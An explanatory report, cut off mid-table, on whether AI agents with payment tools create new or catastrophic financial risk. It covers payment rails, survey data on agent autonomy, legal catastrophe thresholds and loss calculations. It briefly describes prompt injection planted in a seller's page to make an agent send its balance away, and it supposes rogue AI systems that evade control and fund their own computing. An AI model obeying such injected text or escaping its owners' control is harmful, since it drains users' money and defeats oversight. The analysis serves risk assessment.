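# Does giving AI agents access to money create new large-scale or catastrophic financial risk?

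## How can an AI agent move money?

An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal by using tools, which may search the web, edit files or send email. Payment companies and cryptocurrency firms now also offer agents value-moving tools, which can make payments, sign transactions, and transfer, trade or lend assets. An agent with one of these tools can spend real money, sometimes without a person approving each payment.

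Worries about AI agents moving money range from small mistakes, such as buying the wrong thing, to very large failures. A thief may trick thousands of agents at once, many agents may sell or withdraw in the same minute, or an AI system that nobody controls any longer may pay for its own computers. How seriously to take these larger risks depends on who checks an agent's payment, who can stop it, and how long anyone has to reverse it.

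### From a request to a payment

Suppose a user tells an agent to find a replacement pump for a washing machine and order it if it costs no more than $100. The language model only produces text and cannot make the payment itself, so developers give it a list of tools, each with a short description and blanks to fill in, and run it inside a program that monitors its output. The model searches for pumps, reads the shop pages and chooses one. It then writes a tool call, a line in an agreed format that names the payment tool and gives the payee, amount and currency. The program passes this to a payment provider, which checks that the credentials are valid, that money or credit is available and that the payment is within any limits. If the checks pass, the provider executes the payment and returns a confirmation, which the model reads as text.

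Nobody in that chain checks whether the pump fits the washing machine. The provider can establish that the instruction is well formed and comes from someone with access to the account, but not whether the agent understood its user. Some of the formal fields may also go unchecked. When a US bank sends an instant payment through FedNow, the Federal Reserve's service, the Reserve Banks may rely on the receiving bank's identification number even if the name in the order belongs to a different bank. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* (2022), they have no duty to detect the mismatch. If an agent gets a digit wrong, the payment may go through without anyone catching the error.

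### How agents differ from older automation

Computers have moved money for decades without a person approving each transaction. A standing order pays the rent on the first of the month, and a simple trading program sells when a price falls below a threshold its programmers chose. Payment firms have also used AI for decades. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, traces this use back to American Express's Authorizer's Assistant, a 1980s program that applied if-then rules to credit authorisation. In the 1990s, payment firms added neural networks that scored transactions for fraud. According to the note, people still initiated the payments throughout this period, and the AI only helped to assess them.

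A standing order specifies the payee and the amount, whereas the request for a pump gives only a goal and a spending limit, so the agent has to work out whom to pay and how much. A payment the user never spelled out fits poorly with most payment regimes, which, as Davidovic and Tourpe note, require a payment order to trace back to an authorised instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised representative.

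To find the pump, the agent also has to read pages that strangers wrote. The model receives both the user's request and a seller's product description as text, so a seller can plant a sentence in the description that the agent treats as an instruction. This attack is called prompt injection, and it could make the agent send its whole balance to a stranger. False prices can fool a traditional trading program too, but only into trades that its rules already allow.

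The language model behind an AI agent writes by sampling from probabilities over the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), so the same prompt can produce different outputs. Developers can lower a setting called temperature, which makes the model favour the most likely tokens, and in financial uses they typically set it very low. Davidovic and Tourpe think this makes behaviour steadier but doesn't guarantee that a given transaction would come out the same way twice. One test run shows what a fixed rule will do with the same input under the same conditions, whereas a thousand clean runs of an agent are good evidence, but not proof, of what it will do on the next one.

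The line between AI agents and ordinary software isn't sharp. Some trading programs use models that learn from data, and a fast computer can apply a bad fixed rule many times before anyone checks. Before blaming a loss on agents, it helps to ask whether an ordinary script could have caused it.

### One $100 payment on three rails

A payment rail is the system that carries a payment, such as a card network, an instant bank transfer service, or a blockchain. Rails differ most in settlement finality, the point after which neither the payer nor the payment system can undo a transfer. Suppose the agent pays its $100 and the pump never arrives.

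When an agent pays by card, the request goes through the seller's payment processor and the card network to the bank that issued the user's card. That bank screens for fraud, sanctions and unusual bursts of spending, and it can refuse the payment. The agent does not need to see the card number. For example, the payment processor Stripe lets agents start a payment with a method the user has already approved, while keeping the credentials hidden.

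Approval takes seconds, but the user can dispute the $100 payment for months. If the user complains to the issuing bank, the bank can start a chargeback, which takes the money back from the seller, and the seller can contest it with documents. According to Adyen's *Dispute timeframes*, a payment processor's guide for merchants, a cardholder generally has up to 120 calendar days to dispute a purchase, and up to 540 in some Visa and Mastercard cases, such as pre-orders and travel. The banks settle the original payment with each other much earlier, and a chargeback is a new transfer in the opposite direction, so the seller can still lose the money until the dispute window closes.

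An instant bank transfer offers more chances to refuse the payment beforehand and almost none to recover it afterwards. The United States has two such services: RTP, which The Clearing House introduced in 2017, and FedNow, which followed in 2023. On FedNow, the user's bank can decline to send the order, a Reserve Bank can reject it for any reason, and the seller's bank can turn it down. The seller's bank can also ask for more time if it has reasonable cause to think that its customer is not entitled to the money. The Federal Reserve's *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2024) then require it to report by midnight of the next business day whether it accepts, blocks or rejects the payment or is still investigating. If the bank accepts without asking for more time, it must credit the seller immediately, and the payment is then final, usually seconds after the tool call.

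From that point, the user's bank can only request the money back. The seller's bank may return all of it, return part of it or refuse. The Federal Reserve strongly recommends an answer by the end of the next business day, or within ten business days if the bank needs to investigate, which gives a fraudulent seller plenty of time to empty the account. Wire transfers have long been irrevocable too, as the Atlanta Fed's *How do you say irrevocable* (2023) notes, but the newer services run around the clock. Both can also carry far larger payments than $100 for a pump, with a limit of $10 million per payment as of September 2025, according to Benton (2025) in *The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, Regulation E, and Instant Payment Services*.

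A user can sometimes get a refund even when the payment is not reversed. Benton explains that US law requires a consumer's bank to refund an unauthorised transfer reported in time, even if the bank has no right to recover the money through FedNow. The bank then bears the loss. This protection covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so a company whose agent pays from a business account cannot rely on it. It is also unclear whether an agent's mistake counts as unauthorised, since the user gave the agent access. Davidovic and Tourpe argue that it is hard to separate unauthorised use from user negligence under existing rules when an agent misdirects funds.

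### Wallets, stablecoins and the power to freeze

The third rail uses a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in common and no single company controls. Assets on it sit at addresses, and moving them requires a secret key. A wallet is the software that holds the key. Anyone who can use the key can move the assets, whether that is the owner, a thief or an agent. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar, and backed by reserves that its issuer holds. The GENIUS Act, a US law of July 2025, defines a payment stablecoin partly by the issuer's obligation to redeem it for a fixed amount of money (Mayer Brown, *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking*, 2026).

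To pay for the pump, the agent's wallet uses its key to sign a transfer of 100 tokens. The computers on the network check the signature and the balance, then add the transfer to the ledger. No bank reviews it. If a company keeps the key for the user, that company can refuse to sign. Otherwise, only spending rules programmed into the wallet or blocks imposed by the stablecoin's issuer can stop the transfer. Once the transfer is on the ledger, neither the payer nor the network can reverse it, though the seller can choose to send the $100 back. Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that blockchain money creates new kinds of AI harm. They trace this irreversibility to the design of the ledger, where nobody can erase or modify an entry after enough of the computers have agreed on it.

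A blockchain can also store programs called smart contracts, which hold assets and pay them out according to rules in their code. For example, a smart contract might keep the $100 until a courier's system confirms delivery. In most cases nobody can change the code after launch, including the person who wrote it, so a mistake in the rules can't be fixed even while the contract holds money.

Stablecoins are also smart contracts, but their issuers have built in the power to freeze them. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, can block any address from sending or receiving its tokens, though its policy is to do so only under a legal order or when the security of its network is at stake. Tether, the largest issuer, grants some police requests to freeze tokens without a court order. Marino and Juels acknowledge that some blockchain money can be frozen, but question how far such controls reach.

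In practice recall is slow, and freezing tokens does not return the money to the victim. *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say*, an article by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), describes a Wisconsin case in which a scammer first texted the victim around May 2025. In August a court ordered Circle to freeze about 381,000 stolen USDC, and the company did so immediately. In December a judge signed a warrant for Circle to cancel those tokens and issue new ones to the sheriff's office. Circle replied that it had no technical means of doing that, and prosecutors filed a criminal complaint against it. Circle has since said that it reached a general agreement with federal prosecutors on a way to compensate victims. Tether, by contrast, can destroy and reissue its tokens. It told ICIJ that it had helped to freeze about $4.7 billion and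 had reissued $1.1 billion. If those figures cover the same period, less than a quarter of the frozen value has been returned that way.

A stablecoin transfer can take seconds and a court order takes far longer, so a freeze works only if the thief leaves the tokens where they are. If the thief swaps them for bitcoin, which has no issuer, Circle and Tether can't freeze the proceeds. A freeze can also tie up other people's money, because Circle can block a whole address but not individual tokens at it, and a business may keep many customers' money at one address. Few people would go to court over a lost $100, so a freeze is unlikely to help with a loss that small.

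### Three degrees of authority

The payment rail determines what happens after an agent sends a payment. Separately, agents fall into three rough groups by how much they can send without asking anyone.

An agent with the least authority only recommends. It finds a product and fills in the order, and a person reviews and places it. Davidovic and Tourpe describe this as still the typical arrangement. An agent with more authority can pay without asking, within a spending mandate. This is a recorded permission from the user that states what the agent may buy or transfer, for whom and up to what amount. Visa and Mastercard are testing agent purchases under limits of this kind. An agent that acts freely holds the key to a wallet or the full credentials of an account, and is limited only by the balance.

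The owner's risk depends on both the agent's degree of autonomy and the payment rail. An owner who lets an agent spend freely on a credit card will usually have about four months to dispute a charge. With a stablecoin wallet, the owner has seconds to stop a payment. After that, recovering the money depends on the recipient's willingness to return it or on an order to the issuer.

A real spending limit is enforced by software outside the model, which is why the agent's decision should be separated from the authorisation of the payment. An instruction such as "never spend more than $100" is not a real limit, because the agent interprets it like any other text and may misread it or follow a later sentence that contradicts it. Even a real limit can allow more spending than it appears to. An agent with a cap of $100 per payment and no cap on the number of payments can send $100,000 in a thousand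 tool calls, which takes less than 17 minutes at one call a second. Human approval can also become ineffective. If the person approving the orders has stopped reading them, the agent is in practice deciding which orders go through, even if its formal role is only to recommend them.

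## How much financial authority do AI agents have today?

Most AI agents at financial firms still advise people, and few firms let them move money. The most detailed evidence comes from the United Kingdom, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked firms in 2026 how much they let their agents do. Their survey didn't cover individuals and small developers who connect agents to their own cards and wallets, so evidence about them has to come from payment data.

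### What UK firms let their agents do

The regulators published the results of their fourth AI survey, which was voluntary, on 26 October in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The survey closed on 31 July, according to the law firm Burges Salmon (2026), so the answers describe firms as they were by the end of July.

*How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (DIGIT, 2026) reports survey responses from 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies, 105 of which completed the full version, which had detailed questions about agents. The table gives the share of those 105 firms at each level of authority, with the percentages converted into approximate numbers of firms.

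| What the agents may do | Share of firms | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement (broad autonomy) | 2% | 2 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can run several kinds of agent. The share of firms with any agent is also 80%, which suggests that nearly every firm with agents has some that only advise.

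An agent that acts within predefined rules may be updating a customer's record or closing a support ticket rather than making a payment. The most common agents in the survey help staff with office work or write code, and only 16% of firms use agents for automated messages to customers. The share using agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes is at most 9%. That figure includes firms that only plan to start within a year, so the share that lets agents move money today may be well below 9%.

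Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that its results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. Firms with no agents also had less reason to complete the long version of the survey. If none of the 91 firms that skipped it had agents, the share of all respondents with agents would be 43%, about half the headline figure.

The percentages also count every firm equally, whether it is a small lender or a giant bank. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the ten respondents with the most AI held 43% of the AI systems in the survey, and 62% of those that firms rated as highly material to their business. The 2% figure therefore understates how much of the financial system broadly autonomous agents touch if the two firms that have them are among the largest, and overstates it if they are small start-ups.

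### Why other surveys give different numbers

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (April 2026) found that 52% of financial firms had actively adopted agentic AI, the industry's term for AI agents. The survey behind this much-quoted global figure covered 628 organisations across 151 jurisdictions, but the 52% applies only to the 203 fintechs (technology-based financial companies) and 149 traditional institutions among them. The other respondents were AI vendors and regulators.

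"Active adoption" includes the 29% of surveyed firms that were piloting agentic AI and the 23% that had reached the stages the researchers call "scaling" or "transforming". A pilot may run on test data with no access to real money, so the 23% is closer to what most people would mean by using agents.

The Cambridge stages measure how far a technology has spread through a firm, whereas the UK levels measure what an agent may do without a person. A bank that gives every employee an agent for summarising documents would rank high on the Cambridge scale and at the bottom of the UK one. A trading firm with one experimental agent that places its own orders would rank low on the Cambridge scale and high on the UK one. So neither the 52% nor the 23% measures the share of firms whose agents control money.

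The countries and dates differ too. The mix of firms can explain only part of the gap. Adoption was 57% among fintechs and 45% among traditional institutions, so even a sample made up entirely of fintechs would have fallen well short of the UK's 80%. The Cambridge researchers found that 53% of financial firms spend less than $100,000 a year on AI, and that these firms still report high maturity in generative and agentic AI. They suggest that tools packaged by a provider may be easier to adopt than older kinds of machine learning, which would help explain why agents spread so quickly. But buying a ready-made assistant is a much smaller step for a firm than giving that assistant access to its bank account.

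Two surveys in Hong Kong found different rates of agentic AI use at financial institutions. The city's Securities and Futures Commission surveyed 20 large institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates in July and August 2026. It found that 30% used agentic AI and another 25% were piloting it, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查：30%機構已採用 95%料加快應用*. Researchers at the Academy of Finance, who ran their survey between January and July, found that 13% used it and 56% planned to, according to HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90% 金融學院：監管培訓為關鍵*. The regulator's figure is probably higher partly because it surveyed large institutions, and perhaps also because it surveyed them later.

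CIO Dive reports a June finding by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, that 62% of financial services firms have deployed agents and that 93% of those firms give the agents autonomy. That is about 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% in the UK survey whose agents have broad autonomy. The most likely explanation is that the two surveys use "autonomy" differently. If the term includes any step that an agent takes without asking, the better comparison is with the 46% of UK firms whose agents act within predefined rules, and the difference between the surveys is much smaller.

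### Trading and other core financial work

The evidence so far suggests that very few firms let language-model agents trade without human approval, the way older trading programs already do.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee monitors threats to the UK financial system as a whole. Its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) states that there was little evidence of firms using advanced AI for core financial decisions, such as whom to lend to or insure, or in core trading and investment. "Advanced AI" here includes generative AI and complex deep learning as well as agents, so the finding is not only about agents.

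According to the Committee, firms avoid using advanced AI for their most important work because they find it hard to interpret and predict, and judge that the risks outweigh the gains. A business judgement is therefore limiting the use of agents, and many firms could revise it quickly if agents become more reliable or a rival starts making money with them. The Committee expected the risks to grow, potentially rapidly, for a similar reason.

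The Committee also doubted that firms would limit their use of agents to the level that is best for everyone else. A firm that uses agents for payments or trading keeps the savings, while other people may bear some of the losses from increased payment fraud or sharper market swings. The Committee therefore asked the Bank and the FCA to study agents in payments and financial markets specifically.

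By November the Committee had the new survey and reached a similar view. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Committee thinks agentic AI still has limited use in systemically important financial functions, meaning those whose failure would disrupt services that the wider economy relies on. The Committee wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority and independence.

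This judgement is good evidence that agents did not run the core of the UK financial system in late 2026, but weaker evidence about how long that will last, because the technology is changing faster than surveys can measure it. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, notes that agents had become more sophisticated since July and that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

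Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission found agents being used in some trading-related activities, with varying degrees of autonomy and human involvement. "Trading-related" could mean anything from drafting a market summary to placing an order, so the finding doesn't show that agents there trade without approval. In the UK survey, the 9% ceiling applies to trading as well as payments.

### Agent payments outside the banks

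Payment and cryptocurrency companies have moved faster than banks in offering agents ways to pay. Visa's Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard's Agent Pay both replace the card number with a token, a stand-in number tied to a particular agent and to the limits the cardholder sets. The token lets the card network know that an agent is paying.

Cryptocurrency firms offer wallets for agents. For example, the exchange Coinbase publishes AgentKit, a set of tools that lets developers give an agent a wallet for sending and swapping tokens. The developer can open the wallet without a bank's approval and decides how much money to put in it.

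In 2025, Coinbase also introduced x402, an open standard for paying with stablecoins over the web. It is named after 402, a code that means "payment required" and that the designers of the web's basic protocol had reserved for future use. Suppose an agent needs a weather forecast from a site that charges one cent. The agent requests the page, and the site's server replies with code 402, the price and the address to pay. The agent's wallet signs a payment, and the agent repeats its request with the signed payment attached. The server checks the payment, usually through an outside service that also submits it to the blockchain, and then sends the forecast.

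The agent needs no card and no account with the site. This suits very small purchases, which cards handle badly because processors commonly charge a fixed fee of tens of cents per payment. It also lets the agent buy from a seller its owner has never heard of, without the chargeback a card would offer.

Outsiders can count x402 payments because they settle on public blockchains, but a large number of payments can add up to little money. One million one-cent payments total $10,000, less than a company might pay on one ordinary invoice. The count is useful only alongside the total dollar value and the typical payment size.

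Even the dollar total can overstate real commerce. The ledger shows that one address paid another, but not who controls them. A developer testing a new service may pay it thousands of times. A seller may also send money back and forth between its own wallets to look popular or qualify for a reward, which adds to the total although nobody has bought anything. Analysts can remove some of these payments by excluding those between wallets that share a source of funds, but they can't be sure of catching them all. Simple scripts can also use x402, so some genuine purchases involve no AI.

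Card networks, by contrast, know the value of each purchase and have screened the merchant, but their data is private, so outsiders depend on what the companies choose to publish.

In the UK, some of this activity is still being trialled. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that applications to the regulator's AI testing programmes had risen by roughly 50% in a year. Legal 500 reports that the applications included several pilots of agent payments. Business Quarter notes that some financial institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts, which partly limits the most direct way for a personal agent to reach a person's savings.

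### How much money could agents reach?

The total amount of money agents could move if something went wrong matters most for judging how large a loss could be. Neither the surveys discussed here nor payment data gives this total. The surveys report percentages of firms, and payment data records money agents have already spent.

The most a single agent can send is roughly the smaller of two amounts: the money and credit available to it, and the cap per payment multiplied by the number of payments it can make before someone stops it. Take a shopping agent with a cap of $100, a limit of ten payments a day, and an owner who checks the account once a week. Its limits would allow $7,000 between checks, but if the account holds $2,000 and has no overdraft, it can send only $2,000. A company's treasury agent with a cap of $1 million and a limit of 20 payments a day, checked every evening, could send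 up to $20 million. A survey like the UK one would count both simply as agents that act within predefined rules.

Adding up these amounts across the economy would require data on balances, caps and checking times, which the adoption surveys don't supply. The total would also have to count each shared account only once, since a hundred agents drawing on one wallet can't lose more than the wallet holds.

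Access that nobody meant to grant is a harder problem. In the Hong Kong regulator's survey, 90% of institutions had connected AI tools to their internal systems. A coding agent with no authority to make payments may still be able to reach money if it works on a server that stores the password for a payment account. Firms would not report such an agent as one that initiates payments, and many might not notice the connection. DIGIT reports that only around half of the firms in the full UK survey monitor their AI systems on an ongoing basis. According to Legal 500, the FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. Those reports should reveal some of these connections, but only after an agent has used one or come close to using one.

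## What would count as new, and what would count as catastrophic?

Nobody has measured how much money AI agents could reach, so the worst possible loss is unknown. We can still ask whether agents would make a feared disaster new and whether it would be big enough to count as catastrophic. One answer doesn't determine the other, since the 2008 financial crisis was catastrophic but happened without AI agents, and a loss that only an agent could cause might be as small as $40.

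### Is the harm new?

A simple test for novelty is to ask whether a person or an ordinary script with the agent's password could have caused the loss. If neither could have, it is a new kind of harm. If either could have, but only more slowly, on a smaller scale or at greater cost, the agent has amplified a known harm. If the loss would have been much the same, the agent has only carried out a known harm.

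Suppose a company's AI agent pays a fraudster $8,000 for a fake invoice. Clerks have long made the same mistake, so the harm is familiar even though an agent now makes the payment. The company may have to work out who is liable, but old precautions, such as calling the supplier on a known number, still work.

Amplification can change who gets robbed. Say a scammer needs two hours of messages for each attempt and succeeds once in 20 attempts. Each success then takes 40 hours of work, so stealing $100 pays $2.50 an hour. If an agent can hold the same conversation for 50 cents, each success costs $10, which leaves $90 from a $100 theft. The fraud isn't new, but people with little money become worth targeting.

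New kinds of harm are harder to find. The main candidate is an AI system that nobody controls and that earns money to rent its own computers. Police would have no one to arrest for running it, as they would with a criminal business, and it could look for other work if its first source of income ended, which a fixed script can't do.

Most of the dangers that Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr listed in November 2026 are familiar ones. According to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, he warned that agents acting for ordinary bank customers could speed up bank runs, and that reliance on AI models in trading could lead to herd-like behaviour. Both are known harms that agents might amplify. He also worried that banks may be unable to confirm whether a customer has authorised an agent. This is mostly an old problem, since banks have always had to tell customers from impostors,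 although an agent now carries out the transaction. Only his mention of rogue AI agents exploiting weaknesses in the financial system comes close to a new kind of harm.

A new technique doesn't always produce a new harm. Prompt injection works only on software that reads instructions as text, and criminals had no use for it before language models. But when it makes an agent send money to a stranger, the harm is theft by deception, which existed long before language models.

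OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, uses a broader test of novelty to decide which abilities of its models to track. A harm is "net new" if nobody could cause it with existing tools, such as those of 2021, without access to advanced AI. This includes harms that were already possible, but not at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker. The $100 scam could therefore count as net new if nobody could previously have run it so cheaply. A writer who says that agents create "new" financial risks may be using this test or a narrower one, so it is worth checking which.

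OpenAI separates amplification from novelty at a later step, when it rates a model's abilities. It rates an ability "High" if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector" with no ready precedent. In September 2026 it gave a model the Critical rating for cybersecurity for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security holes and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction, provided it has suitable tools and access. But the rating describes the model's ability and doesn't show that the resulting harm would be new. If someone used the model to empty a bank's accounts, that would be a familiar kind of theft even if the method had no precedent.

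Whether a loss counts as new also depends on the baseline, which here is 2021. Instant payments and fast trading programs were already in use then, so a loss that they alone could cause is not new. If the baseline moved forward every year, it would eventually include agents, and nothing they did would count as new.

### How regulators define systemic risk

Financial regulators judge the size of a risk by its effect on the economy. In 2009 the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board gave the G20 governments a definition of systemic risk that officials still use. Under that definition, systemic risk is the risk that damage to all or part of the financial system disrupts financial services in a way that could seriously harm the real economy, meaning the production of goods and services.

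The definition doesn't include a dollar threshold. An investment fund could lose $5 billion and close without causing systemic trouble if its investors can absorb the loss. A payment system that fails for two days could cause systemic trouble without losing any money, if employers can't pay wages and shops can't pay suppliers. Without a threshold, regulators have to use judgement, and two of them may disagree about the same event.

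"Systemic risk" has a second meaning in AI regulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, uses the term for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control over a model. An AI developer can therefore report on "systemic risk" without discussing banks.

### The thresholds in deaths and dollars

AI laws do set numerical thresholds for catastrophe. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers of the models trained with the most computing power. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Property can be intangible, so bank balances and digital tokens probably count.

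New York adopted the same numbers in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two states use the same definition of catastrophic risk.

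OpenAI has two standards. For legal compliance, it uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses, close to the Californian figures. Its Preparedness Framework sets a much higher bar for "severe harm": thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework's figures date from April 2025 and may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document.

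| Standard | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk, 2009 definition for the G20 | No number | No number, but serious harm to the real economy |
| SB 53 (California) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property |
| RAISE Act (New York) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion in property |
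| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage |

The highest monetary threshold is at least 200 times the lowest. A theft of $1.5 billion would exceed California's threshold but be less than 1% of the amount OpenAI calls severe. The thresholds for deaths will rarely matter for purely financial harms, so "catastrophic" means very little there without a dollar amount.

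One billion dollars is also small for the financial system. Just 101 payments at FedNow's limit of $10 million each would exceed it. A loss of that size would be severe for the victims, but most banking systems would survive it.

### What SB 53 leaves out

SB 53 excludes any "loss of value of equity" when counting property losses towards its $1 billion threshold, so a fall in share prices doesn't count, however large it is. A likely reason is that share values can easily move by this much. A company worth $3 trillion loses $1 billion in value when its shares fall by about 0.03%, which can happen within minutes on an ordinary day.

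The exclusion leaves most stock market crashes outside the law. It doesn't mention bonds, currencies or stablecoins, so a collapse in their value might still count. It is less clear whether New York has the same exclusion, because California put it in a separate section of the law, outside the definition that New York shares. However, the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists it among the exclusions from catastrophic risk.

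SB 53 also requires the model to have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Trading agents that cause a crash by selling shares lawfully would do none of these, so the law wouldn't cover the crash even without the equity exclusion. If an agent misreads a currency and overpays suppliers by $2 billion, the loss is above the threshold but probably doesn't qualify, because an honest mistake isn't theft. If a gang closely supervises its AI while it steals $2 billion, the theft may not qualify either, because it had human oversight, unless the model also evaded its developer's control.

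The law is also a poor fit for bank runs. When customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in a single day in 2023, they were moving their own money. An agent that withdrew its owner's money on the owner's instructions would not be stealing, even if the bank then failed.

These gaps make sense because California's legislators wanted large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report the resulting harm within 15 days. They weren't trying to regulate financial stability, so a systemic crisis can fall outside their definition of catastrophic. A $1.5 billion theft from one cryptocurrency exchange could meet that definition without harming any bank.

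### Stolen money and lost output

If a thief takes $1 million from a company, the company is $1 million poorer and the thief is $1 million richer, so economists call the theft a transfer. The company's loss is real, and society also bears some costs, such as the investigation and extra security. But the country's capacity to produce goods hasn't fallen by $1 million, because every factory and worker is still there.

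In a financial crisis, banks that fear losses stop lending, companies cancel projects, and people lose their jobs. Money lost to a thief or a lucky trader ends up with someone else, but nobody gets the houses that builders would have built or the work that the unemployed would have done. Courts therefore can't recover these losses as they can stolen money.

In *How Bad Was It?* (2013), Tyler Atkinson, David Luttrell and Harvey Rosenblum of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the 2007–09 crisis cost the United States $6 trillion to $14 trillion in lost output. That is 40% to 90% of one year's output, or $50,000 to $120,000 per household.

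The range is wide because the estimate depends on how fast output would have grown without the crisis, which nobody can observe, and on how long the gap lasts. If the housing boom had pushed output above a level the economy could sustain, some of the apparent loss would have happened anyway. Even the low end is 6,000 times the threshold in SB 53, so it is a useful upper benchmark for claims that agents could cause "another 2008".

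A theft can become a crisis if the victim can't borrow to cover the loss. A company that loses the money in its payroll account will pay its staff a few days late if it can borrow, but otherwise it may close for a month and lose that production as well as the stolen money.

### How fast losses add up

The direct loss from a faulty or hijacked agent depends on a few quantities:

direct loss = rate of outflow × time until stopped × share not recovered

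Money flows out at rate r until someone stops it after time t, but the total outflow can't exceed F, the funds the agent can reach. If a share q of the outflow is recovered, the loss is (1 − q) × the smaller of r × t and F.

If an agent sent out $50,000 a minute for 45 minutes from an account with enough money in it, it would send $2.25 million. If the owner recovered 40%, the direct loss would be $1.35 million. These numbers are invented, but older software has caused a larger loss. In 2012, a faulty trading program cost the firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

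Now suppose 2,000 companies use the same agent software, and one flaw makes all their agents fail in the same way. The direct loss is 2,000 × $1.35 million, or $2.7 billion. The table shows how this loss changes with faster detection or better recovery.

| Case | One account | 2,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes, nothing recovered | $2.25 million | $4.5 billion |
| 45 minutes, 40% recovered | $1.35 million | $2.7 billion |
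| 45 minutes, 90% recovered | $225,000 | $450 million |
| 5 minutes, 40% recovered | $150,000 | $300 million |
| 5 minutes, 90% recovered | $25,000 | $50 million |

The shared flaw has the largest effect here, multiplying the loss by 2,000. No single account's loss comes near $1 billion, but the combined loss from 741 identical failures exceeds it. Stopping the payments after five minutes cuts the loss by a factor of nine, and recovering 90% of the money instead of 40% cuts it by a factor of six. The share recovered depends largely on the payment rail.

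A shared flaw is dangerous even if it doesn't raise the average loss. Suppose each of the 2,000 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, about two fail each day and lose roughly $2.7 million in total, which an insurer could plan for. If they share a flaw that makes them fail together, they all fail about once every 1,000 days and lose $2.7 billion that day. The long-run average is the same, but only the shared flaw can cause a loss above $1 billion in one day. Even with that flaw, 500 days in a row without a loss are more likely than not, so a long clean record doesn't rule out a loss that large.

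A faster agent sends more money each minute and may empty the account before anyone can react. At $500,000 a minute, an account with $2.25 million is empty in four and a half minutes, so someone who responds to an alarm after five minutes stops none of the transfers. Once an agent can empty the account before anyone reacts, the loss depends only on how much money was in reach and how much is recovered. Keeping less money in the account then works better than a quicker alarm. With $600,000 in each of the 2,000 accounts, the direct loss would be $720 million at either speed.

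Multiplying by 2,000 is a simplification, because companies will have different balances and limits, and some will notice sooner than others. The software provider they all depend on might also help end the failure by switching off every agent at once after the first complaint. However, banks might recover a smaller share of the money if they receive thousands of claims in the same hour.

Direct losses alone would be unlikely to match those of the 2008 crisis. At $1.35 million per account, a $6 trillion loss would require about 4.4 million accounts, and $10 trillion would have to leave them before anyone stopped it. A disaster on that scale would have to come mostly from knock-on effects, which the formula omits. The 2,000 companies might fail to pay their own suppliers. Their banks might have to cover some of the losses, and customers of unaffected banks might withdraw their savings because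 they don't know which bank is next. Investors who need cash might sell shares and bonds, which lowers prices for everyone else who holds them. How far these effects spread depends on who has borrowed from whom, how much capital the banks hold and how quickly a central bank lends to them, so the same $2.7 billion loss could be manageable for insurers or could start a panic.

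## How do agents lose money through error or deception?

An agent can send money to the wrong place because it gets a detail wrong, forgets what it has done, misunderstands its user, relies on a broken tool or follows a stranger's instructions. Clerks and ordinary software make most of these mistakes too, and businesses have checks that normally catch them.

| What goes wrong | Example | Check that would normally catch it |
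|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount or payee | The agent pays $1,000 on a $100 invoice | Software compares the payment with the invoice and a list of known suppliers |
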